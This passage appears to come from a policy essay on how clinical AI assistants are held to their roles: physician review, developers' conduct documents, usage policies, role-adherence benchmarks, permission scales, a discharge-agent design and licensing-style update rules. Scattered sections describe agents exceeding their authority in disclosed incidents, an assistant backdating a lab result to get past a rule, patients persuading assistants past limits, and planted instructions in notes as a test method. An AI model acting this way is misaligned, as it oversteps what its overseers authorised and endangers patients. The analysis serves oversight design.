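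The AMA responded with a framework that keeps physicians at the centre of care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His remarks do not answer the claim about error rates. Ackerson (2026) replies more usefully in *AI sees data. Clinicians see people*. As a physician assistant in intensive care, Ackerson sometimes acted on a feeling that something was wrong when the scans and scores showed no change, and says patients did better as a result.

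Such memories may leave out the false alarms, but they do show that a human check is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something the system does not. For example, a clinician at the bedside can see the patient's colour and breathing, while a physician who approves an online renewal from a history taken by the AI has little to add.

### Keeping a person responsible

Emanuel and his co-authors make a good case against requiring a physician to approve every output of a proven system. But someone still needs to be responsible for the service as a whole. That is a different job from approving single decisions, and it remains necessary even when those approvals do harm.

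Somebody has to measure the system's error rate among the patients it actually serves. American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model at hundreds of sites before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the overall pattern. This supports Price's view that individual clinicians are poorly placed to inspect software. It also shows why someone with access to all the results needs the authority to switch a system off.

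Injured patients also need someone who is accountable to them. England's health service has received its first negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor in the harm, according to an article that Sánchez cites. Yet El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 reports for *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* and found none that studied accountability or compensation after an AI error. They also warn that having a professional at the end of a process does not prove that the review was informed, timely or independent.

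A signature can hide the fact that nobody has taken responsibility for the work. In England, some resident doctors signed off physician associates' work without knowing whether doing so was their job. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) explains that a physician in the United States may be liable for following a harmful AI recommendation or for ignoring a helpful one. A company could use such a physician mainly to absorb blame. The person responsible should therefore have the time and information to judge the system and the power to stop it. The company should remain liable for faults that no reviewer could reasonably have found.

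The right amount of case-by-case approval depends on the task. Informatics leaders at the hospital group NYU Langone expect AI to adjust blood-pressure drugs without human review within about five years, because the steps follow established guidelines and use readings taken at home (MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop*). A written protocol suits work like that. Case-by-case approval still makes sense at the start, when nobody knows the error rate, and for longer where a mistake could be fatal.

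A service can also test whether its reviewers are worth keeping. It could add invented renewal requests to the physicians' queue, some safe and some unsafe, and count how many unsafe ones the physicians approve and how many safe ones they refuse. Those counts would supply *d* and *f* for these physicians, and repeating the test every few months would show whether their skill was fading.

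## How developers and deployers hold an AI assistant to its role

A physician who reviews prescription renewals can catch only the mistakes that reach the review queue. Most limits on an AI assistant apply before review, through its developer's training and the instructions and access the deploying company gives it.

Suppose a clinic builds an assistant on a general-purpose model to renew prescriptions. The assistant may renew listed blood-pressure drugs at the same dose. A patient writes that their readings have gradually risen and asks it to double the dose. Five layers of control could prevent the assistant from changing the dose.

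| Layer | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's conduct document | Behaviour that no customer should be able to switch on, and conflicts between instructions | Its rules are general, and training instils them imperfectly |
| The developer's usage policy | Customers who build a service that the developer forbids | The developer may never find out |
| The clinic's instructions | Requests outside the assistant's job | They omit the case, the model misapplies them, or a patient talks it round |
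| Tools and data | Any action for which the assistant has no tool or password | The clinic grants too much access, or the harm needs only words |
| Logs and escalation | Mistakes that got past the other layers | Nobody reads the log, or the assistant misses a case it should hand over |

### Three conduct documents

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The version from OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

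- Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody else can override.
- System: OpenAI's rules that may vary with the product or the user's age.
- Developer: instructions from a company that builds a service on the model, such as the clinic.
- User: requests from the person using the service.
- Guideline: weak defaults that context alone can override.

The clinic's limit on doses is a developer-level instruction, so the patient cannot lift it. Quoted text, images and tool output carry no authority by default, so a photographed letter with an order to double the dose would not count as an instruction.

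OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom, trusting that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market." Competition may well correct a role that is too narrow, but it is less likely to correct one that is too wide, because some patients would prefer an assistant that changes doses on request.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged.

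Several additions to OpenAI's Model Spec concern role limits. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act or performing it indirectly, so an assistant barred from changing doses should not ask a second agent to change them. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Preferences that a model infers from earlier conversations may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. One of the Spec's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

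Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The bank details example is one of these, since almost anyone would check them. The renewal assistant would face a harder case if the patient said their own doctor had approved the higher dose by telephone. The clinic's rule would still take priority over the patient's request, but a model trying to serve the clinic's intentions might conclude that the clinic would not object.

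One change loosened a limit by moving the instruction to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on a comparison with people. It asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for the ways Claude differs from a human. The standards it lists include staying within the scope of what Claude has been asked and authorised to do. Even when a company narrows Claude's job, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of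 action.

The comparison helps when the clinic's instructions don't cover a case, but it does not by itself determine where the role ends. An exemplary physician might raise the patient's dose, while an exemplary nurse who cannot prescribe would refer the question to someone who can. Claude can follow the right example only if someone has specified which professional it resembles.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Suppose the clinic's software rejects a prescription renewal because a blood test is out of date. An assistant might enter the old result under today's date to finish the job. Microsoft's code forbids that, and a tester can check compliance fairly easily by blocking the permitted route and watching what the model does. But the patient may run out of tablets if the assistant just stops, so the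 assistant needs a person to pass the case to.

These documents affect a model mainly through training, which is imperfect. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A clinic that reads the Spec learns what OpenAI is aiming for, but it still has to test how the model behaves.

### A usage policy binds the customer

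Usage policies set terms for the people and companies that use a model, unlike conduct documents, which are written largely for the model itself. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that the terms had not changed in this respect and that ChatGPT would keep helping people understand legal and health information.

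The policy works like a private version of a law on reserved acts, with loss of access to the model as the main penalty. It could stop a company bound by OpenAI's terms from selling unsupervised dose changes. However, it does not define "appropriate involvement". Having a physician approve each renewal would presumably meet that requirement, but it is less clear whether the monthly sampling in the last stage of Utah's contract with Doctronic would be enough.

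The policy is also hard to enforce. A model that receives a question about amlodipine through another company's software cannot determine whether a physician will read the answer. The 2025 Spec similarly says that in such applications the model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. OpenAI would have to learn about the arrangement from the customer, usage patterns or a complaint.

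### What the deploying company writes down

The clinic's instructions are usually the only layer that describes the particular job. Many agents also load separate instruction files for specific tasks. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a public library of 163 such files, covering work from genomics to clinical research, and reports an explicit scope limit in only 10 of them.

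The company that maintains the library did the count, so it was not independent, and Kassis and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound. A missing limit also matters less in a file about drawing graphs than in one about patients. Still, by a keyword count, 104 of the files have a section on when to use them and 126 give a procedure or a decision rule. Their writers usually described the work but seldom its limits. A trained nurse can interpret a broad definition like Florida's, but an agent may have only the file and its general training.

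Even a well-written file may not hold an agent to its role. Kassis and colleagues warn that an agent can omit steps, change their order or skip a condition that should make it stop. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Measuring whether assistants stay in role

*OffTopicEval*, by Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), tested whether models given a narrow job would accept requests within it and decline others. Some off-topic requests were worded to look like part of the job. The score combined both abilities, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

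Among 20 models with publicly available weights, a Mistral model scored highest, at about 80%. Llama 3 models scored about 24%. Reminding one Llama model of its instructions alongside the user's request raised its score by 41%, which suggests that some failures came from losing track of the assigned job rather than failing to recognise an off-topic request. Much stronger models have replaced those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to today's assistants. The test also covered only conversation, but an agent with tools can take actions outside its role.

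A high score can still leave room for a determined user. If an assistant declines an out-of-role request 99% of the time and a patient rewords it ten times, the chance that it agrees at least once is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

At 80%, the chance is about 89%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, but a real assistant might become firmer after the first refusal, or the patient might learn which wording works. A clinic should therefore test persistent requests as well as single ones, and count how often the assistant wrongly refuses a renewal that is part of its job.

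Few companies publish evidence of this kind. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) cites an index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 had no disclosed internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing. Some developers of those 25 agents may have run tests privately, but unpublished results would not help a hospital choose an agent.

### Separating capability from permission

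The clinic must also decide how much its assistant may do without asking. A strong model can make that decision harder, because people easily mistake success at a task for a reason to let the model do it alone. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scales to separate what a model can do from what it may do without asking. Zheng, Dong and colleagues work for the oil company ExxonMobil and designed the scales for its internal reviews of AI projects.

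The capability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. The permission scale, called the Allowed Autonomy Level, runs from A1 to A5.

| Level | The human's part | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work and calls the agent when needed | Carry out one bounded task |
| A2, "instructions on" | Asks for advice, then decides and acts | Recommend and analyse, but take no action |
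| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Act in several steps, if a human approves, the action is reversible or a safeguard limits the damage |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and constraints beforehand | Finish open-ended work without approval of each step, even where a step is irreversible |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | Make and carry out decisions under those policies |

Reviewers begin with the system's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have. A C3 system, for example, may go no higher than A3. They then choose a level by considering the possible harm, whether people can undo it, and who will answer for it. If the risk is unacceptable, they lower the level. If it is still unacceptable at A1, the developers must redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues also say that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. They expect most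 real uses to stay between A1 and A3.

Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's capability and permission separately, which fixes a weakness in the autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues. The test for those levels could give the same level to a weak agent and to a strong one built to stop and ask. Zheng and colleagues would record the weak agent as low in capability and the strong one as high in capability but low in permission.

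The permission scale has its own weakness, because it combines independence with the breadth of the work. Its levels move from a single task to a workflow, a whole system and finally an organisation. An assistant that renews one drug at one dose without approval does very narrow work very independently, so it fits none of the levels well. The five parts of a role boundary avoid this problem by describing the act and the degree of independence separately.

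Reversibility can also be hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a software repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. A prescription falls between them. The clinic can cancel it until the patient takes the tablets, so the same renewal might qualify for A3 if a physician checks it within the hour but require A4 if the check comes a month later.

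In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners and proposed a related hypothesis for others to test. They suggest that an agent's authority should match the testing, technical containment and oversight around it, since too much authority creates danger and too little causes needless delay. Their interviews also suggest that practice often precedes the rules. In one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the policies, much as England's hospitals employed physician associates long before anyone settled the role.

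### A hospital discharge agent

Arora and colleagues show what a written boundary could look like for an agent that prepares hospital patients to go home. They developed the design as an illustration, with advice from two experienced practitioners, and no hospital has tested it. One coordinating agent directs three others, which compare medicines, deal with insurers and bookings, and draft instructions for the patient.

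Before writing any permissions, the team must justify using an agent and name a benefit in advance, such as cutting discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Arora and colleagues use the same procedure to reject an agent for reviewing software code, because a simpler system would do that job.

| Permission | Discharge agent |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists, retrieve scheduling information |
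| May only advise | Flag differences between medication lists, draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| May never do | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |
| Must stop | When missing chart data remains unresolved for two hours, a system is unavailable or a clinician overrides it |
| Must hand over | When a conflict remains after a set number of attempts, or a time limit passes |

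In an invented example, a patient is admitted to hospital after fainting. The ward stops her amlodipine, but her pharmacy record still lists it. The medication agent may read and compare the ward and pharmacy records without asking anyone. It reports the discrepancy to the coordinating agent, which drafts discharge instructions for a clinician and marks the discrepancy in them. The medication agent may not decide which record is right, even if the explanation seems obvious.

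If the note explaining why the ward stopped the drug is missing, the agents may look for it for up to two hours, after which they must stop and give up control. If the task's time limit passes, the coordinating agent transfers the whole context to the on-call clinician so nobody has to start over. An agent may never send the instructions to the patient, even if a message in the chart says to.

In this design, the people who write the requirements decide how long an agent should keep trying. Most instructions give an agent a goal without specifying when to give up, and Arora and colleagues identify that omission as a common cause of runaway behaviour. But they do not say how many attempts the discharge agent gets before it must escalate a conflict. The hospital has to choose the limit, and a low one will interrupt clinicians often while a high one will keep patients waiting.

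The advisory tier also depends on the clinician, who may sign a draft that omits the discrepancy because it looks complete.

### Limits on tools and data

This kind of boundary holds best when software enforces it. If the discharge agent has no password for signing orders, it cannot sign one, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. The clinic could limit its renewal assistant the same way by connecting it to an ordering tool that accepts only listed drugs at the existing dose. A patient who talked the model into doubling the dose would still receive the old prescription.

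A written list of tools may not provide this protection. In the library that Kassis and colleagues describe, 100 of the 163 files list the tools the agent may use. Most of these lists are broad, with 94 including the ability to run commands on a computer and 92 the ability to write files. The lists are advisory and have an effect only if the software running the agent enforces them.

Tools that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can both read charts and send email can disclose a patient's records. Arora and colleagues would therefore forbid certain combinations and require a human or automatic check before any step that changes a record. They also want testers to hide false instructions in discharge notes and look for ways to gain extra powers by linking tools.

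Blocking an assistant's access to laboratory results prevents it from leaking them, but also from detecting that a patient's kidneys are failing. The clinic has to decide which risk is greater for each kind of record.

Limiting an assistant's tools helps least when the dangerous act is something it says. The renewal assistant might leave the prescription unchanged but tell the patient to take two tablets a day. Limits on its ordering tool can't prevent that, or stop it from telling a patient their diagnosis, which is the first controlled act on Ontario's list. For such acts, the clinic must rely on the model's training and instructions, perhaps with a second system that screens replies. Google used such a system to stop AMIE from giving individual advice.

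### Agents that exceed their authority

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its agents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In some of the cases it disclosed that year, agents treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had approved.

An instruction to finish a task seldom lists the obstacles that an AI agent may remove. A person usually relies on custom to judge what is allowed. A ward nurse whose manager wants the beds free by noon knows they still cannot sign discharge orders, because only the law can grant that power. An AI agent may have no equally firm line between what would help complete the task and what someone has authorised. The rule against indirect workarounds in OpenAI's revised Spec and the list of forbidden acts in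 the discharge design are both meant to provide that line.

The disclosures show that capable agents can misjudge their authority while doing ordinary work, without a malicious user. Testing only for deliberate attempts to misuse an assistant would miss these cases. The disclosures cannot show how common such behaviour is, because they report incidents without counting all the tasks that agents performed.

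Logs help people find such behaviour and work out which layer failed. The discharge design records every access to patient data and every escalation, with the evidence that triggered it. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Being able to stop an agent is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and an agent can send many prescriptions before a weekly review.

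Escalation can work sooner, but it depends on the agent recognising that it has reached the limit of its role. An agent that wrongly treats a request as permitted will not escalate it. The clinic can reduce this dependence with automatic triggers, such as a rule that sends a nurse every request mentioning a dose. That rule would catch the patient with rising readings, but also many patients who only want to confirm their current dose.

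### A model has no licence to lose

The threat of losing a licence influences nurses before they act, even when no one is likely to check. It does not always work, as the reports of Florida nurse practitioners working outside primary care suggest, but it gives each nurse a personal reason to learn the limits of their role.

A model has no such stake, but its developer has something to lose. One goal of the 2025 Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. That gives OpenAI a strong reason to prevent scandals, but a weaker one to prevent small excesses that nobody reports, such as an assistant suggesting a slightly higher dose to a patient who comes to no obvious harm.

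Developers have some advantages over licensing boards. They can put a model in the same tempting situation thousands of times and count how often it oversteps, which no board can do with a nurse. They can also block an action by removing the tool it requires, whatever the model's training has inclined it to do. But copies of a model share the same faults, so a model that misapplies a rule may do so in every clinic that uses it, whereas a nurse who misunderstands one endangers their own patients.

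A licence also protects the professional against the employer. A nurse whose clinic orders them to change doses without authority can refuse and cite the statute, and they have a reason to refuse because complying could cost them their licence. An AI assistant's limits come mostly from the clinic. If the clinic rewrites the assistant's instructions to allow dose changes and connects a tool that can make them, the only remaining limits are the developer's fixed rules, the developer's usage policy and the law.

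## Revising a boundary when abilities change

Idaho recognised diagnosis and treatment as part of a specially trained nurse's work in 1971. In 2026 New Jersey's legislators were still deciding how many supervised hours a nurse practitioner (NP) needs. AI developers replace their models within months, so if AI roles changed as slowly as NP law, legislators would be setting limits for systems that had already been replaced.

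### California's pilot projects

Since 1972 California has let health workers try tasks outside their legal scope at approved sites, while evaluators collect results that legislators can use. The *Health Workforce Pilot Projects Program Overview*, published by HCAI, the state department that runs the programme, lists 175 applications, 121 approvals and 77 projects that led to a change in the law. Those 77 are 64% of the approved projects, although some of the laws might have passed anyway.

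The department sends each application to the licensing boards and professional associations and holds a public meeting before its director decides. Utah gave its medical board no such notice of the AI prescribing pilot. Sponsors in California must be non-profit educational institutions, community hospitals, clinics or government agencies, so an AI company would probably need a hospital or clinic to apply on its behalf. The programme's rules also refer to health care personnel, and it is unclear whether software could qualify.

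The best-documented recent trial concerns paramedics. California paramedics were traditionally limited to treating people at the scene of an emergency and taking them to an emergency department, according to the Healthforce Center at UCSF, which evaluated the trial. Starting in 2015, 20 projects in 14 communities tested seven other tasks. Coffman and Blash (2020) reported in *Update of Evaluation of California's Community Paramedicine Pilot Program* that the projects had enrolled 9,482 people by March 2020 and that no adverse outcome was attributable to the projects.

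| Task | People enrolled | Main result | In the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting patients after a hospital stay | 1,801 | Fewer readmissions than in the past, except among one project's heart failure patients | No |
| Helping frequent emergency callers find other services | 398 | Large falls in calls and ambulance journeys | Yes |
| Watching tuberculosis patients take their drugs | 52 | Patients more likely to get every dose than with clinic staff | Yes |
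| Treating hospice patients at home | 401 | Share of calls ending in an emergency department fell from 80% to 27% | Yes |
| Taking people to a mental health crisis centre | 4,017 | 2.1% transferred to an emergency department within six hours | Yes |
| Taking people to an urgent care centre | 48 | 4% transferred within six hours; centres turned away another 19% | No |
| Taking drunk people to a sobering centre | 2,765 | In San Francisco, 1.7% transferred within six hours | Yes |

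The safety checks were stricter than in ordinary practice. *Key Findings from Evaluation of Health Workforce Pilot Project #173* (Coffman, Wides and colleagues, 2020) reports that each project had an emergency physician as medical director and reviewed every patient's records. But counting only transfers within six hours can miss an illness that becomes obvious the next day. The total of 9,482 also combines very different tasks. Even with no adverse outcomes in that total, the true rate could be as high as about one in 3,200, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 48 urgent care patients alone, it could be as high as 6%.

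The state's emergency medical authority changed the trial in response to results while it was running. In Butte County, heart failure patients returned to hospital more often than the partner hospital's earlier patients had. The other four follow-up projects visited everyone at home, so the authority made Butte do the same, but readmissions there still did not fall. The authority also ended the urgent care projects, because few callers met the strict criteria and many called when the centres were closed. Some centres were reluctant to treat conditions they could have handled safely, so allowing paramedics to take patients there was of little use without the centres' cooperation.

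The law that followed allows five of the seven tasks, according to the Center for Health Care Strategies' *Evaluation of AB 1544 Community Paramedicine and Triage to Alternate Destination*. The pilot thus let legislators accept some parts of a wider role and leave out others. But more than six years passed between the pilot's approval in November 2014 and the law taking effect in January 2021, and the state renewed the pilot a year at a time. A developer could replace an AI model many times in that period.

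### Sunrise reviews and Australia's plan

Several American states use sunrise reviews, in which a government agency examines whether an occupation needs regulation before legislators create a licence for it. These reviews can stop a profession from getting a licence it wants mainly to keep competitors out, but they do not show that any particular practitioner is safe.

Australia has a similar entry test for its national registration scheme. A profession must show that its work poses a significant risk of harm to the public, and then that the benefits of regulation clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Many Australian laws authorise only registered professions to perform certain tasks, which can bar unregistered professionals, such as dietitians and speech pathologists, from work they are competent to do.

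Mark Cormack, a former health official, completed Australia's Scope of Practice Review in October 2024. The final report, the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Unleashing the Potential of our Health Workforce* (2024), recommends regulating some tasks by the risk of the activity instead of listing the professions that may perform them. Protected titles would remain. Risk-based regulation would apply to tasks that several professions share or could share, and to new tasks, if they meet a risk threshold and the change is in the public interest. The report proposes starting with laws on drugs and poisons, radiation and mental health.

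Cormack also proposed an independent body to advise ministers on major changes of scope. Its members would not represent governments, industry or professional organisations, which should reduce the influence of incumbents. The body would consider changes that were high risk or promised large improvements in access, patients' experience or productivity.

Regulating by activity could suit AI because legislators would not have to decide which profession a system resembles. Ontario's list of controlled acts works roughly this way for people. But the risk of an activity also depends on who performs it. Ordering a blood test is fairly safe when a clinician will read the result, and much less so when nobody will. A rule based on activity would still need to specify how independently the system may act and who is responsible for the outcome.

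Australia has been slow to adopt the plan. The Australian Department of Health's *Unleashing the Potential of our Health Workforce* web page says a taskforce is preparing combined advice on this review and three others. In May 2026 ministers deferred a related proposal from a separate review, which would base how strictly each profession is regulated on its risk. The Health Ministers Meeting's *Response to the Independent Review of complexity* (2026) did accept a revision of the risk test for new professions.

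The professional disputes have also continued. *Final Scope of Practice Review revealed*, from the general practitioners' (GPs') college, RACGP, includes a warning that fragmented care leaves clinicians "working blind" because they do not know what others have done. In New South Wales, a GP resigned from a state advisory group, but the health department said it would still extend pharmacists' scope (O'Donoghue, 2026, *NSW Health 'committed' to expanding scope*). Pilots can postpone a national decision as well as inform one, and *Time to move beyond prescribing pilots* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes a report calling for a nationally consistent approach to pharmacist prescribing.

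### Why a human licence fits a changing model badly

A licensing board can examine a nurse once and rely on the result for years, because the licence covers one person whose skill usually changes slowly. A company can copy an AI model to a thousand clinics in a day and replace it overnight. The new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one did well.

Mistakes are also distributed differently across clinics that share a model than across individual clinicians. Suppose each of 1,000 clinicians has an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding how a new drug interacts with blood-pressure tablets. About 20 will get it wrong, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 30. If 1,000 clinics instead use the same model, and it has a 2% chance of containing that mistake, there is a 98% chance that no clinic has the problem and a 2% chance that all of them do.

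The expected number of clinics with the problem is 20 in both cases, but the spread around it is very different. With *N* practitioners and a probability *p* of the mistake, the standard deviations are:

Separate errors: √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) ≈ 4.4

Shared errors: *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 140

The real contrast between clinicians and copies of a model is less extreme, because clinicians learn from the same textbooks and copies of a model may answer differently when patients word things differently. Even so, one confirmed error by a model is a reason to check every clinic that uses it. Giving an update to a few clinics first also makes sense, so that a shared fault harms fewer patients before anyone finds it.

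A licence also relies on skill carrying over from one case to the next. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a poor assumption for AI. They describe each clinical use by eight features, including condition, setting, task and authority, and count billions of combinations. In their view, validating a system for one combination provides minimal evidence about its performance in another.

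Taken literally, the argument for testing each combination separately would make licensing impossible, since nobody could test billions of them. Some evidence surely carries over, for example from adults of 50 with high blood pressure to adults of 55. The argument is most persuasive when a system gains authority, because if it has only suggested tests to physicians, its mistakes have never gone straight to a laboratory.

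### When an update makes a new practitioner

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will make and test them, and how they will manage the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA's latest guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Some changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

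This works best for changes that a manufacturer can describe beforehand, such as retraining an image classifier on scans from a new machine. It works poorly for an assistant built on another company's general-purpose model. When that company replaces the model, thousands of behaviours may change at once, and the assistant's maker cannot list them in advance.

The yearly retest that Bressman and colleagues propose for renewable licences could leave two versions untested if a developer replaces its model three times a year. Bergman's licence covers a specific model, so a replacement would presumably need a new licence and another supervised period. That would be safer, but clinics might keep an older, weaker model to avoid the extra work.

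Arora and colleagues recommend testing every model upgrade for whether it stays within its authority and follows its rules for handing over cases, as well as for accuracy. A more accurate version might still begin to place orders that the old one only suggested. They also want developers to set acceptance thresholds and plan how to return to the earlier version. Their hospital discharge agent would need clinical sign-off for each upgrade.

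Where a system is used also matters. Bergman told Penn LDI that a White House plan for voluntary review of powerful models before release is aimed at the wrong level for medicine, because clinical risk arises where an institution deploys the model. The same update might be trivial for an assistant that books appointments but dangerous for one that takes medical histories.

A workable rule would be to treat an updated system as a new practitioner when the old test results no longer predict how it will behave in its role.

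| Change | Example | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Small repair to the same system | A clearer question about fainting | Rerun the tests and keep the permission |
| New underlying model, same role | A new version takes the same histories | Retest fully and restore close supervision for a period |
| Wider role, whatever the model | The assistant starts to order tests | Apply for a new permission |

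### Triggers for widening, narrowing and suspending a role

An expiry date ends a permission unless somebody decides to renew it, which guards against the unplanned drift that happened with England's physician associates. California's original paramedic projects rely on a section of the state's Health and Safety Code, *Existing community paramedicine pilot program*, that expires in 2031. But renewal can become routine, particularly once patients depend on a service. For AI, a permission should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the model changes.

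Outcome thresholds suit decisions to widen a role because they require positive evidence. They need enough cases, as Utah's small first stages show, and the urgent care projects had far too few. Thresholds can also justify narrowing a role, but someone has to decide beforehand what happens after a bad result. When Butte's readmissions were too high, officials changed the protocol, and they continued the project after the change failed to help. That may have been right, since the project did better with other conditions, but officials would have had to explain their decision if they had set a threshold in advance.

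Incident reports provide the quickest grounds for suspending an AI system, since one serious case may reveal a fault in every copy. But so many mistakes go unreported that a lack of reports is a bad reason to widen a system's role.

Regulators can also compare a system with the care patients would otherwise get, which favours allowing it in a town with no physician. But poorer places could then end up with permanently lower standards, so regulators should review a permission granted because of a shortage if the shortage ends.

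### Who should have to prove what

The Cicero Institute's bill puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Supporters of this approach can point to nurse practitioners, who had randomised trials in their favour by 1974 but still spent decades asking for independence. Refusing a safe service also harms people who can't get an appointment, and that harm doesn't appear in incident reports.

The British Medical Association took the opposite position on physician associates. The case for putting the burden on the company is stronger for AI than it was for the associates, because the company controls the updates, holds most of the data and can run thousands of tests before involving any patient. Bressman told Penn LDI that states should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms."

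A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *P* be the probability that a wider role is safe, *B* the benefit to patients if it is, and *H* the harm if it is not. On average, widening the role helps if *P* × *B* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *H*, which means:

*P* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the possible harm of a wider role is nine times the benefit, a regulator should be more than 90% sure before agreeing to it. If patients have no other care and the benefit triples while the possible harm stays the same, 75% is enough. Opponents of a wider role tend to emphasise the harm, while supporters emphasise the benefit. Introducing the role to a few patients first reduces the possible harm, so the regulator can allow that start with less evidence.

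A company that seeks a wider role for its system should have to prove its case, but the standard of proof should be lower where patients have no alternative. A regulator should be able to suspend a system on credible signs of a serious shared fault, without waiting for proof, and the company should have to show that it has fixed the fault. But permanently narrowing a role may take away care that patients rely on, so the regulator should have to show that patients will be better off overall.

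The main objection to easy suspension is that physicians could shut down competitors by complaining about them. A short time limit would help, with an independent reviewer deciding whether to extend the suspension. A fallback, such as returning to the previous version or having a physician approve each decision, would also help by letting the service continue during the investigation.

### From a new model to a new permission

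Suppose an AI assistant takes histories from adults with high blood pressure at one clinic, and a physician reads each history and orders any tests. When the developer releases a new model, the company that sells the assistant wants to install it and also let the assistant order blood tests for kidney function, potassium and thyroid hormone without approval.

The clinic first tests the new model in the old role, because if it installed the model and widened the role on the same day, it could not tell which change had caused a problem. The test uses simulated patients, 300 of whom have a warning sign. The new version finds slightly more of the signs than the old one, 287 compared with 285, but it misses more of the patients who have fainted. It identifies only 48 of those 60 patients, while the old version identifies 58.

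The clinic rejects the update. The company repairs the fault, and the clinic tests the repaired version on new cases, because the company might have tuned it to the old ones. This time the assistant identifies 59 of 60 patients who have fainted and does as well as before on the other warning signs. It then takes histories from real patients, and physicians go back to checking those histories closely.

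Next, the clinic tests the wider role without letting the assistant order anything. For 1,000 patients, the assistant records which tests it would order, and physicians make their own decisions without seeing its choices. Independent physicians then judge which tests each patient needed, including when the assistant and the clinic's physicians agreed, since both could be wrong.

The clinic set two limits in advance. The 95% confidence interval for missed tests must stay below 5%, and the assistant must propose unnecessary tests for no more than 10% of patients who need none. Of 200 patients who need a kidney or potassium test, the assistant misses three, or 1.5%. The interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the assistant meets the first limit. It fails the second because it proposes unnecessary tests for 90 of the 800 patients who need none, or 11%. For 60 of those 90, the only unnecessary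 test is for thyroid hormone. Without that test, the figure falls to about 4%.

| Part of the boundary | Old role | Company's request | Clinic's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Takes histories | Also orders three blood tests | Also orders kidney and potassium tests |
| People served | Adults with high blood pressure | No change | No change, but anyone who reports fainting goes to a physician |
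| Setting | One clinic | No change | No change |
| Independence | A physician orders any tests | Orders without approval | A physician approves the first 500 orders; the assistant then orders alone |
| Who answers | The medical director | No change | The medical director, with a named physician to read every result |

The company did not ask for the named physician, but the clinic needs one because a test showing dangerously high potassium does not protect the patient if nobody reads the result over a weekend.

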